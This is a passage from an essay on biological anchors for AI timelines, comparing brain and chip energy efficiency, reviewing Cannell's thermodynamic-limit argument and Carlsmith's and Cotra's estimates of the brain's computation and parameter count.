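The usual figure of 20 watts for the whole brain comes from metabolic measurements, such as those Balasubramanian reported in 2021. William Levy and Victoria Calvert published a more detailed audit the same year, which *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) summarises. They start from 17.0 watts of glucose. The brain leaves about 11% of this unoxidised and loses another 8.89 watts as heat, so about 6.2 watts reach its cells as ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. The grey matter of the cortex, which contains most of its synapses, gets 3.09 watts of this. White matter, the long-distance wiring, gets 1.85 watts, and the cerebellum and other regions get the rest.

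Both 20 watts and 3 watts are reasonable figures for the brain's power. The 20-watt figure is comparable to the power a computer draws at the wall, and the 3-watt figure to the power that reaches one group of its circuits.

Levy and Calvert also separated computation from communication, and found that communication takes 35 times more energy in the human cortex. This ratio depends on where one draws the line. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) divides the energy of one spike, the electrical pulse that a neuron sends, as follows:

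- 45.7% for carrying the spike along the neuron
- 27.0% for synaptic activity in the dendrites, the branches where a neuron collects its inputs
- 10.0% for releasing chemical messengers at synapses
- 17.3% for support cells and for keeping the neuron ready to fire

If the energy used in dendrites counts as computation, and the energy used to carry the spike and release neurotransmitters counts as communication, the ratio of communication to computation is about 2 to 1. By both counts, communication uses more energy than computation, as it does in chips. But a forecaster who took only the "computation" part as the brain's power would be dividing an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s by a small fraction of its energy use, which would make the brain look many times more efficient than a chip whose figure includes everything.

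### FLOP per joule for chips and brains

Dividing a chip's operation rate by its power gives its operations per joule. Nvidia's specifications for the B200, a data-centre chip of its Blackwell generation, list about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and a maximum power of 1,000 watts. This comes to about 2.25 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so each FLOP uses about 150 million times the Landauer limit. In 8-bit arithmetic, the chip does twice as many operations for the same power. These are peak rates, and real workloads run at lower ones.

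For a brain, the answer depends on the FLOP/s one assumes:

| Assumed rate for the brain | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Compared with the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹¹ | 4.5 times fewer |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹³ | 22 times more |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2,200 times more |

At Moravec's rate, the low one, the chip is already more efficient than the brain. At the high rate, it is more than 1,000 times less efficient. The choice of rate changes the result by a factor of 10,000, far more than other choices do. Using the 3.09 watts of cortical grey matter instead of 20 watts would multiply the brain's efficiency by 6.5, and using 8-bit arithmetic would double the chip's. Sandberg made this point years earlier, writing that assuming a number of operations and then calculating their energy use "will give you any answer you want".

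Counting synaptic events avoids assuming a number of FLOP. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) assumed an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Dividing by 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey he used were below the lower figure, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers came close to it or passed it. He says the gap may close within a decade if present trends continue. The comparison is still uncertain because it treats a synaptic event as equivalent to one operation on a chip. If replacing each event takes 100 FLOP, the brain's lead is 100 times larger.

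*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) calls brains by far the most energy-efficient computers known, and notes that a human brain uses over a million times less power than the largest supercomputer. It also accepts that the brain's efficiency in FLOP may remain unknown until someone establishes a biological equivalent, a "BioFlop". This uncertainty weakens the efficiency claim, because the power comparison does not account for how much computation each system performs. Frontier was the fastest supercomputer when *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) described it. It used 21 megawatts, about a million times the brain's power, but performed 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, nearly 1,700 times the middle estimate for the brain. On that estimate, the brain is about 600 times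 as energy-efficient per FLOP as Frontier.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near physical limits

In the 2022 essay, Cannell compared the brain with the best possible machine instead of with current chips, and concluded that the brain is probably within about an order of magnitude of the thermodynamic limit for its size. This conclusion would matter to forecasters because, if the brain is that close to the limit, engineers who match it will have little room left to improve their hardware, and progress beyond human level is likely to be slower.

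Cannell estimated the minimum energy for the brain's wiring and for its synapses. For the wiring, he modelled an axon or a metal wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit along by copying it from one tile to the next. Each copy takes about as much energy as a reliable switch, 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The brain has roughly 10⁹ metres of wiring, or 10¹⁸ tiles, and each tile copies about 10 bits a second, so the wiring needs about 1 watt.

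Cannell treated each synaptic event as an analog multiplication, with the result represented by the number of charged particles that flow. That number varies at random by about its square root, so distinguishing 2ᵇ levels takes about 2²ᵇ particles. Eight bits of precision therefore take about 65,000 particles, or about 10⁻¹⁵ joules at 0.1 electronvolts each. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ events a second, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell compared these minimums with a usable power of about 10 watts. He also noted that about 10⁵ ions cross the membrane at a typical synapse, which is close to the calculated number.

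On this account, chips are less energy-efficient than brains mainly because they move weights between memory and processor. A brain-sized network has about 10¹⁵ bits of weights. Moving all of them 3 centimetres from a memory chip to a processor would take about 3,000 joules, and doing so 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this transfer by storing each weight in the synapse that uses it.

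In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking these claims, in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. One participant could not reconcile the conclusion with basic biology, because sending a spike across a synapse involves about 10,000 messenger molecules and thousands of ions, which the cell then has to pump back, and every step is irreversible. The participant could not see how such a process could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit. Cannell replied that a synaptic event does far more than handle one bit, since the synapse reads a stored weight, multiplies it by the incoming signal, passes on the result and updates the weight. He argued that doing the same digitally would take 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, so the many ions provide precision and are not redundant.

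That reply depends on how much precision the brain needs. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate of 4.7 bits for the information in a synapse. By Cannell's formula, 4.7 bits of precision require about 100 times fewer particles than 8 bits. Cannell expected this objection and argued that the most precise synapses dominate average energy use, because energy rises steeply with precision. He also based the 8-bit figure partly on artificial networks, which need about that much precision to learn well, so his estimate of the brain's physical limit depends partly on how engineers currently train networks.

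Another participant objected that Cannell had confused the computation needed to model a synapse with the computation the synapse performs. Simulating the gas in a container might take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but nobody would say the gas performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The brain could also be doing a lot of work that contributes nothing to thought, just as some artificial networks have many neurons that a programmer can remove without changing the network's behaviour. Cannell answered that we still count a graphics chip's FLOP the usual way when it runs a student's badly designed network, because how well the software uses the hardware is a separate question.

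I think Cannell is right about this by definition, since hardware efficiency ignores what the operations achieve. But this definition also limits what the argument can show, because even if every synapse were at the thermodynamic limit, a different algorithm could need a thousandth of the operations. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* notes that Joseph Carlsmith, whose report on the brain's computation Cannell cites, was careful to estimate only the FLOP/s needed to model the brain well enough to reproduce its performance.

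The most damaging objections were to the wire model. Byrnes pointed out that the physical minimum energy for sending a bit over a distance is zero, or close to it, and that in a short metal wire the voltage rises everywhere at practically the same time. No tile copies a bit to its neighbour, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for each tile the bit crosses. One prize-winning entry gave a counterexample based on the published specifications of a coaxial cable. With a 1-watt signal, 100 metres of the cable loses 0.906 watts and can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. That is less than 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's lower bound of about 10.

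Cannell conceded that he was wrong to call the bound "fundamental". He said it described a trade-off at the nanometre scale, where a designer who wants less energy per bit has to accept larger or slower wires. As evidence for the trade-off, he noted that axons and chip wires use similar amounts of energy despite their different materials. Byrnes thinks this is a coincidence, because his own formula, based on the 500 millivolts that transistors need, gives about the same figure for chips. That result also means that Cannell's point about memory's energy use holds for present chips even if the tile model is wrong.

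Gietelink Oldenziel awarded $150 to each of four participants for advancing the debate rather than for being right. In the *Award Ceremony* post, he described himself as a layman who had gone from very sympathetic to Cannell's view to much more sceptical of it. He called the tile model "likely invalid" but still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

Without the tile model, the case that the brain is within an order of magnitude of the minimum energy is weak. The minimum for wiring was larger than the minimum for synapses at most of Cannell's values, and assuming a different precision can lower the synapse estimate by a factor of 100. Sandberg instead counts the bits lost in a simple model of spiking neurons, about one per neuron per spike, or 10¹¹ a second for the brain. At the Landauer limit, this would take less than a billionth of a watt, which puts the brain some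 11 orders of magnitude above the minimum. The weaker claim that the brain makes good trade-offs for a machine with huge memory and little power is more plausible, and it doesn't require the brain to be near any limit.

### Energy per word

None of these comparisons measures useful work, so Olin-Ammentorp compared the energy that people and language models use to produce a word. People speak at about 200 words a minute, and dividing the brain's 20 watts by this rate gives about 6 joules a word. He took published measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia data-centre chips and counted two tokens per word. The models used distinctly less energy per word than people.

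This reverses the ranking by watts. The chip draws hundreds of watts and the brain only 20, but the chip produces so many more words that it uses less energy per word. The result doesn't show that chips perform more operations per joule, since a model with few parameters can use little energy per word even on less efficient hardware, as in the worked example.

The models' advantage also depends on serving many users at once, which engineers call batching. To produce a token, a chip has to load the model's parameters from memory, and it can share that cost among all the requests it is processing. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

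E(b) = (mb + k) ÷ b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, m is the energy that each request adds, and k is the fixed energy of loading the parameters. With large batches the result approaches m. With a single request it is m + k, and loading the parameters can dominate. A brain always works with a batch of one. It also holds far more in memory, between 59 and 590 terabytes by Olin-Ammentorp's estimate, against 288 gigabytes for the largest system in the survey.

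The energy per word also depends on how much of the brain's energy is attributed to speech. Someone who is talking is also seeing, hearing and keeping their balance. According to *The restless brain*, performing a task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%. Counting only that increase gives at most 0.3 joules a word, which could again mean that the brain uses less energy per word than AI. Olin-Ammentorp counts the full 20 watts because the other processes aren't optional. This seems right for measuring the energy needed to have a person do the work, but the lower figure is closer to the energy used for language itself.

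The comparison also assumes that a model's words are worth as much as a person's. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried to correct for differences in ability in a much simpler setting, but no comparable correction exists for people and language models. They compared conventional networks with spiking networks, which communicate in pulses as neurons do, and divided each network's estimated energy by a measure of how complex a function it can represent. Which type used less energy by this measure depended on the network's width and depth and on how rarely its neurons fired.

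The brain still uses far less energy than AI to learn. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a human body uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a 10-billion-parameter model, a small one by current standards. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that brains learn over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy. Both compare total energy, not energy per operation.

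### Turning sunlight into FLOP

The evolution anchor in Cotra's AI forecast is 10⁴¹ FLOP, the product of 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, 10²¹ animals and 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal. Critics replied that this omits the animals' environment, which a developer might also have to simulate. Ege Erdil proposed an upper bound that would cover both the animals and their environment. He converted the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun to FLOP at the Landauer limit, which gave 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

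Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, thought the Landauer limit was too generous, because no organism computes that efficiently. They instead used the FLOP per joule of a human brain, which gave an upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and that of a whole human body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. They considered both conservative, since the average process on Earth turns energy into computation less efficiently than a person does. They preferred the whole-body figure, which is about a fifth of Cotra's.

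These totals are hard to reconcile with the sunlight the Earth receives. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or about 5 × 10³³ joules over a billion years. At the brain's 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, this energy would give about 3 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, millions of times more than Ahuja and Schmidt's figure. At the Landauer limit, with one erasure per FLOP, it would give about 2 × 10⁵⁴ FLOP. The published bounds must therefore be based on only a tiny part of the sunlight, or contain an error.

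Even if the energy estimate is right, the method can't independently check Cotra's anchor. The conversion rate for a brain is its assumed FLOP/s divided by its power, so any uncertainty in the FLOP/s carries over to the bound. Assuming 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹³ raises the bound by four orders of magnitude for the same energy. The Landauer version avoids this problem, but it bounds the bits that any physical process could have erased, including the warming of rocks and water, which takes up most sunlight. Ahuja and Schmidt themselves call the conversion of FLOP to intelligence "abstract and weird".

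### What energy per operation changes in a forecast

In Cotra's condition for when a developer can afford a training run, better hardware efficiency can raise the FLOP available per dollar but does not change the FLOP required.

Energy use has a limited effect on cost because electricity is a minor part of the price of computation. In the prize thread, Byrnes argued that an AI server could use 1,000 times the brain's power and its electricity would still cost less than a worker on his local minimum wage. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, that much power, 20 kilowatts, costs a dollar an hour. Cannell largely agreed, though he thought that energy matters a great deal for robots and that chips would run short before power.

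At Christiano's figures for the V100 ($3,000, 300 watts and five cents per kilowatt-hour), the chip would use about $530 of electricity in four years of constant running. Free electricity would have cut the total by 15%. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, this is worth about seven months. (The estimate leaves out cooling and buildings. Chips that use less energy per operation are also often cheaper per operation for other reasons, such as smaller transistors, and a forecast should count that gain in the price.)

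Power supply can matter more for very large runs. Cotra's median estimate for short horizons is 10³¹ FLOP. At the B200's peak efficiency, a run of that size would use 4.4 × 10¹⁸ joules, or 140 gigawatts for a year. Chips ten times more efficient would reduce this to 14 gigawatts, which could determine whether anyone can build the data centre.

An estimate by the physicist Lawrence Krauss shows how predicting when AI will arrive from energy use alone can go wrong. In 2015, as Sandberg recounts, Krauss estimated that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, while a brain needs about 10 watts. Closing a gap of 10¹² would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at three years each. Sandberg notes that efficiency had been doubling about every 1.6 years, which alone would cut the wait to 63 years. He also calculates that Krauss's figure implies at least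 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, far above most estimates for the brain. With the efficiency of a B200 at its peak rate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 440 watts, leaving a gap of between five and six doublings, or about 16 years at Krauss's pace. That is only the wait until a computer matches the brain's power use, and a developer can already run a 440-watt machine.

Stiefel and Coggan argue that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because its computations would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. According to Chiel and colleagues, Stiefel and Coggan took their benchmark from the Blue Brain Project, which tried to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. The argument therefore depends on assuming that AI must do as much computation as a detailed brain simulation.

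Measuring the energy a neuron uses can't show whether that assumption is right. Sandberg compares two standard models of the same neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the currents through the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP for each millisecond of activity, while Eugene Izhikevich's simpler model takes 13. If the simpler model is good enough, a machine needs about 90 times fewer FLOP, but the neuron uses the same number of joules either way.

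## Neuroscience estimates of the brain's computation and size

Any estimate of the brain's FLOP/s depends on how much biological detail a machine has to reproduce, as the 90-fold gap between two standard models of the same neuron illustrates. For most of the brain, nobody knows how much detail is needed.

The estimate behind Cotra's forecast comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do. After talking to more than 30 experts, he concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He stresses that the evidence is thin. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons,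 since 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

### Enough, minimum and equivalent

Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs. Counting the bricks in the only existing bridge gives a number that is enough, but the minimum could be much lower. If that bridge is made of steel, the number of bricks "equivalent" to it has no clear meaning without specifying what the bricks have to do.

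The FLOP/s equivalent to a brain could likewise mean several things. Carlsmith distinguishes the computation needed to do the same tasks by any method, to do them in a brain-like way, and to do them with a system that engineers could find. A fourth category covers other analogies with computers. Cotra's F is for a system that engineers could find with 2020 methods. The tenfold multiplier used to produce it makes sense only if the starting figure doesn't already include the inefficiency of present software.

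### Four ways to get a figure

Carlsmith's four methods give these ranges:

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Retina, as a detector of edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Retina, as imitated by neural networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | Visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | Landauer's principle and 20 watts | At most 7 × 10²¹ |
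| Communication | Comparison with a V100 chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | Traversed edges per second | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model how cells signal to one another. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model can leave out everything else. For synapses the sum is

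FLOP/s = (synapses) × (spikes per second at each synapse) × (FLOP per spike)

Carlsmith puts the computation at the brain's synapses at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, by multiplying the number of synapses, the average firing rate and the FLOPs per spike at each synapse. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. He uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second per neuron, far below the 100 that some older estimates assumed. A calculation he cites found that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells, so recordings can overstate the average. In the simplest model, a spike takes one FLOP at each synapse, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs to cover complications.

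The model must also compute when each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, this again takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper figure is roughly enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron. Carlsmith allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which he counts among the largest uncertainties. He expects other signals, such as those from slowly diffusing chemicals, to add little.

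This range assumes that a synapse requires no computation except when a spike arrives. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, each requiring at least one FLOP. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a machine might not need to model each one. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger. Many earlier estimates also fall between 10¹² and 10¹⁷, but this is weak support for the range because most of them multiply synapses by firing rates in the same way.

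The limit method is even looser. Its estimate of 7 × 10²¹ assumes that each FLOP erases one bit, and it drops to about 10¹⁹ if each FLOP erases as many bits as the multiplier circuits in current chips do. Neither figure is a strict ceiling, because the brain may compute without using anything like a standard FLOP.

### How the functional method can count a multiplier twice

The functional method starts from a machine that already does part of the brain's job and scales up. Carlsmith (2020) sets out the steps for vision in a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so running the network at that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith then makes two guesses that he calls "very made-up". In the middle case, a network would need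 100 times more FLOP to classify images as well as people do, and the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. The result is

10¹⁰ × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

This is an estimate of how much computation a machine with EfficientNet's algorithms would need to do everything a brain does. If engineers designed a network that did equally well on a tenth of the FLOP, the estimate would fall tenfold, even though the brain had not changed. So a forecaster who takes this figure as the anchor, then multiplies it by ten because machines use computation less efficiently than brains, counts the same inefficiency twice. In Cotra's formula, an unnecessary factor of ten in F would raise training FLOP by a factor of about 63.

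Estimates of the retina's computation depend heavily on the software assumed to replicate it. Moravec estimated 10⁹ calculations per second by assuming that the retina detects edges and motion. Neural networks that predict the output of its cells need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to light, but the networks may also use more computation than necessary, and nobody knows how much of the gap each explains. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain multiplies the estimate by between 1,000 and 1,000,000, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, synapses or something else.

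Cotra's forecast mostly avoids double-counting algorithmic efficiency because its estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain rests mainly on the mechanistic method. That method estimates the computation a digital computer would need to run the brain's own algorithm, so a separate factor can account for how machine algorithms compare with it. Averaging all the methods into one anchor would count part of that factor twice.

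### Traversed edges per second

Counting messages avoids the question of what each message computes. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* does this with traversed edges per second, or TEPS, a measure designed for supercomputers. The benchmark times a computer as it searches a large random graph, a set of points joined by links, and the score is the number of links it crosses in a second. In a brain, neurons take the place of points and synapses the place of links:

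TEPS = (1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴

Sequoia, the best supercomputer of 2014, scored 2.3 × 10¹³, which is within the brain's range and about a thirtieth of its upper end. The comparison assumes that crossing a link does as much as a spike. It also ignores that a point in the benchmark's network has 32 links on average, while a neuron has several thousand. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, since search time depends mainly on the total number of links.

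The brain's TEPS score and the mechanistic estimate of its computation are both calculated by multiplying synapses by firing rates, so an error in either input affects both. AI Impacts values TEPS as a relatively independent complement to estimates of computation, but that is true only of the computers' scores, which engineers measured.

The range of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s comes from multiplying TEPS by the ratio found in eight top supercomputers, which had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. That ratio depends on how much arithmetic hardware and wiring their designers included, and there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in a brain. TEPS is more useful unconverted, as a check on whether a machine with enough FLOP/s can also move its data fast enough, as Carlsmith assumes in his estimates.

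### Synapses and parameters

The obvious measure of size, for architectural efficiency, is the number of connections. The largest open model in Li's sample has 1.6 trillion parameters. Li infers the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they get right, and estimates about 5.3 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 Pro and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5, with an error of about threefold either way. If GPT-5.5 Pro has 5.3 trillion parameters, a brain has 20 to 190 times as many synapses.

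*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) cites evidence that about 90% of a neuron's excitatory synapses have a nearly negligible effect on its voltage. These synapses may be a reserve for later learning. Leaving them out of the count would cut the brain's lead tenfold.

The brain's storage capacity also depends on how much each synapse stores. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) compared synapses in rat brain tissue that connect the same axon to the same dendrite. These synapses have had the same history of activity, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. From these differences, they estimated that a synapse stores 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish 26 sizes. Other estimates that Carlsmith collected range from 0.25 to 5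 bits.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random data, which contain no patterns to generalise from. The amount a model memorised rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels instead and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a finished model, and reached 2.0 bits per parameter with one of them. That is a lower bound, because training was short and the measure ignores partly learned sequences.

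The figures of 4.7 and 3.6 bits measure different things. The 4.7 bits per synapse comes from counting the states that an observer could tell apart by looking at the synapse directly. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that such a count gives only an upper bound, since a brain has to retrieve the information through the firing of its neurons. By the same method, a parameter in 16-bit arithmetic holds 16 bits, over four times the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues could recover. If synapses lost the same proportion, they would yield about one bit each.

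A brain also stores information in the pattern of connections between its neurons. If a new synapse could form with any of n partners, its location alone can store up to log₂ n bits. Beniaguev cites a reconstruction in which about ten unused axons pass within reach of each connection, which would add about 3 bits per synapse. Whichever of these corrections are applied, the amounts stored by a synapse and a parameter are within a factor of about ten of each other, and most of the difference in total memory comes from the number of synapses and parameters.

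### Total and active connections

Comparisons of computation should count the connections in use at a given moment rather than all those stored. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) contrasts transformers, which multiply across billions of parameters at every step, with brains, where only a small fraction of neurons spike at any moment. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, between 2% and 20% of synapses, or 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁴, carry a spike during one of Cannell's 200-millisecond moments. The illustrative model in the worked example uses all of its trillion parameters for every token, so the brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many connections as the model has parameters, but only 2 to 200 times as many active ones.

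Mixture-of-experts models similarly have separate counts for total and active parameters. The total is a better predictor of memory. In Li's data, it accounts for 67% of the variation in these models' factual scores, compared with 41% for active parameters.

Sparse AI models are an imperfect parallel to brains. A router selects which blocks of the model will run, and the model skips all computation in the others. But whether a neuron fires depends on its inputs, so a machine that imitates it may have to keep calculating its voltage between spikes.

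### Imitating a single neuron

Some neuroscientists think each neuron does far more than add up its inputs. Beniaguev's thesis includes a 2021 study, with Idan Segev and Michael London, that tried to measure how much more. They trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a type of neuron in the cortex. They needed a network with five to eight layers to get a good fit. When they removed the simulated cell's NMDA receptors, which make the effect of one input depend strongly on others nearby, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

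Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to run a seven-layer network from an earlier draft of the study. The network performs about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions for each millisecond of activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

There are several reasons to doubt that a machine needs that much:

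- The draft itself treats the network's size as an upper bound and suggests that a smaller one may exist.
- The networks predicted exact spike times and voltages, which may be more than the brain's work requires.
- The target was a simulation that received random inputs, and nobody can yet record all of a living neuron's inputs to check how realistic either is.
- As with the simulated gas in the objection to Cannell, needing a large network to predict a system doesn't show that the system can do what the network can.

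The draft proposed testing the last point directly by teaching a living neuron a task that such a network can do, like recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, but Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

Simpler models have also done well on related tasks. In a 2003 study that Carlsmith lists, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron, compared with 82% for a one-layer network. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a general reason to expect this. Dendrites form a tree, so a neuron can't have more branching points than inputs. In Carlsmith's illustration, a neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function takes 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, raises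 this only to 1,120, and even one branch per input would raise it only about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if the branches need recalculating every millisecond while the rest of the estimate counts only spikes, because then 100 or 1,000 branches could multiply the total by a similar factor.

The study is better evidence for a high FLOP estimate than for a high parameter estimate. The seven-layer network has about 9 million weights for a cell with 1,278 synaptic inputs, or about 7,000 per synapse. But most of those weights describe the physics of one type of cell, and Beniaguev puts the number of neuron types at several hundred. A machine could in principle reuse one set of weights for every cell of a type and store only the differences between cells, but it would still have to run the calculation separately for each cell.

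### From FLOP to parameters

Cotra derived the parameter count in the training formula by dividing F, 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, by the computation each parameter does in that time:

parameters = F ÷ (FLOP per parameter per pass × passes per second)

Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. Cotra judged that 0.1 to 10 passes per second would be enough, based on how often synapses fire, how fast people read and speak, and human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second per parameter, and therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Because a model with fewer parameters would need less data, Cotra expected researchers to aim for a high ratio of FLOP per second to parameters, and settled on about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

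This falls within the range for synapses, but the agreement is not independent evidence. The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s came from multiplying the number of synapses by a rate of work per synapse, so dividing by a similar rate, after the extra factor of ten, roughly recovers the number of synapses.

The table shows how much the choice of ratio changes the result when F, the horizon and the exponent (Cotra's median of 0.8) are held constant.

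| FLOP per parameter per second | Parameters | Training FLOP compared with Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10¹⁷ | 100 times more |
| 10 | 10¹⁵ | 2.5 times more |
| 30 (Cotra's choice) | 3 × 10¹⁴ | Same |
| 1,000 | 10¹³ | 16 times less |
| 13 million (genome anchor) | 7.5 × 10⁸ | About 30,000 times less |

A standard language model that processes five tokens a second, roughly human reading speed, performs 10 FLOP per parameter per second, which is close to the value Cotra chose. But across the full range of values she considered plausible for ordinary networks, training FLOP vary by a factor of about 1,600, even when the estimate of the brain's computation stays the same.

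### The genome as a parameter count

The last row of the table assumes one parameter for each byte of the human genome, or about 750 million parameters. The rationale is that evolution selected among short genomes that produce large brains, rather than among all possible large brains, and researchers might find a similar shortcut. Cotra paired this anchor with horizons of 1 to 32 years, on the view that the model has to acquire abilities that evolution selected over whole generations. The long horizons offset much of the saving in parameters, and the median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, compared with 10³⁸ FLOP for the long-horizon estimate with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

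At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold about 80,000 times as much information as the genome, so the genome can't specify each synapse individually. Zador and colleagues describe the genome as a compact set of rules from which the brain organises itself, with useful priors such as edge detectors in place before any particular task begins. The genome is therefore more like a model's design and starting point, while the synapses are more like its trained parameters.

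Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a model as compact as the genome. It would have to perform millions of operations a second for each parameter, which would make it more like an ordinary program than a present neural network. Designing it would take a much better understanding of how brains develop, and even then, present training methods might not be able to search the space of such models. Cotra thought it more plausible that developers would train an ordinary large network, with the genome limiting only how many long-horizon examples the network needs.

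A calculation about mice counts against both readings. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. With 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one hour-long example per parameter, and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, training would take 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which Cotra priced at about $2 million. Researchers could easily have afforded that in 2020, but despite various attempts, none had produced a model that could learn a complex new game from a few minutes of experience.

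## Experiments on how much experience people and machines need

Learning a new game from a few minutes of play is an example of data efficiency. Cotra's best-supported reason for raising the lifetime anchor also concerned data efficiency, since models train on many lifetimes of experience. The largest language models clearly take in far more text than any person does, but researchers dispute how much of that difference comes from the learning method. The rest could come from what people already know when they start a task, from their other senses, or from how much computation they do on each experience.

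### Counting words and counting what children see

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio of training tokens to words is 100,000 at 20 trillion tokens and a million at 200 trillion.

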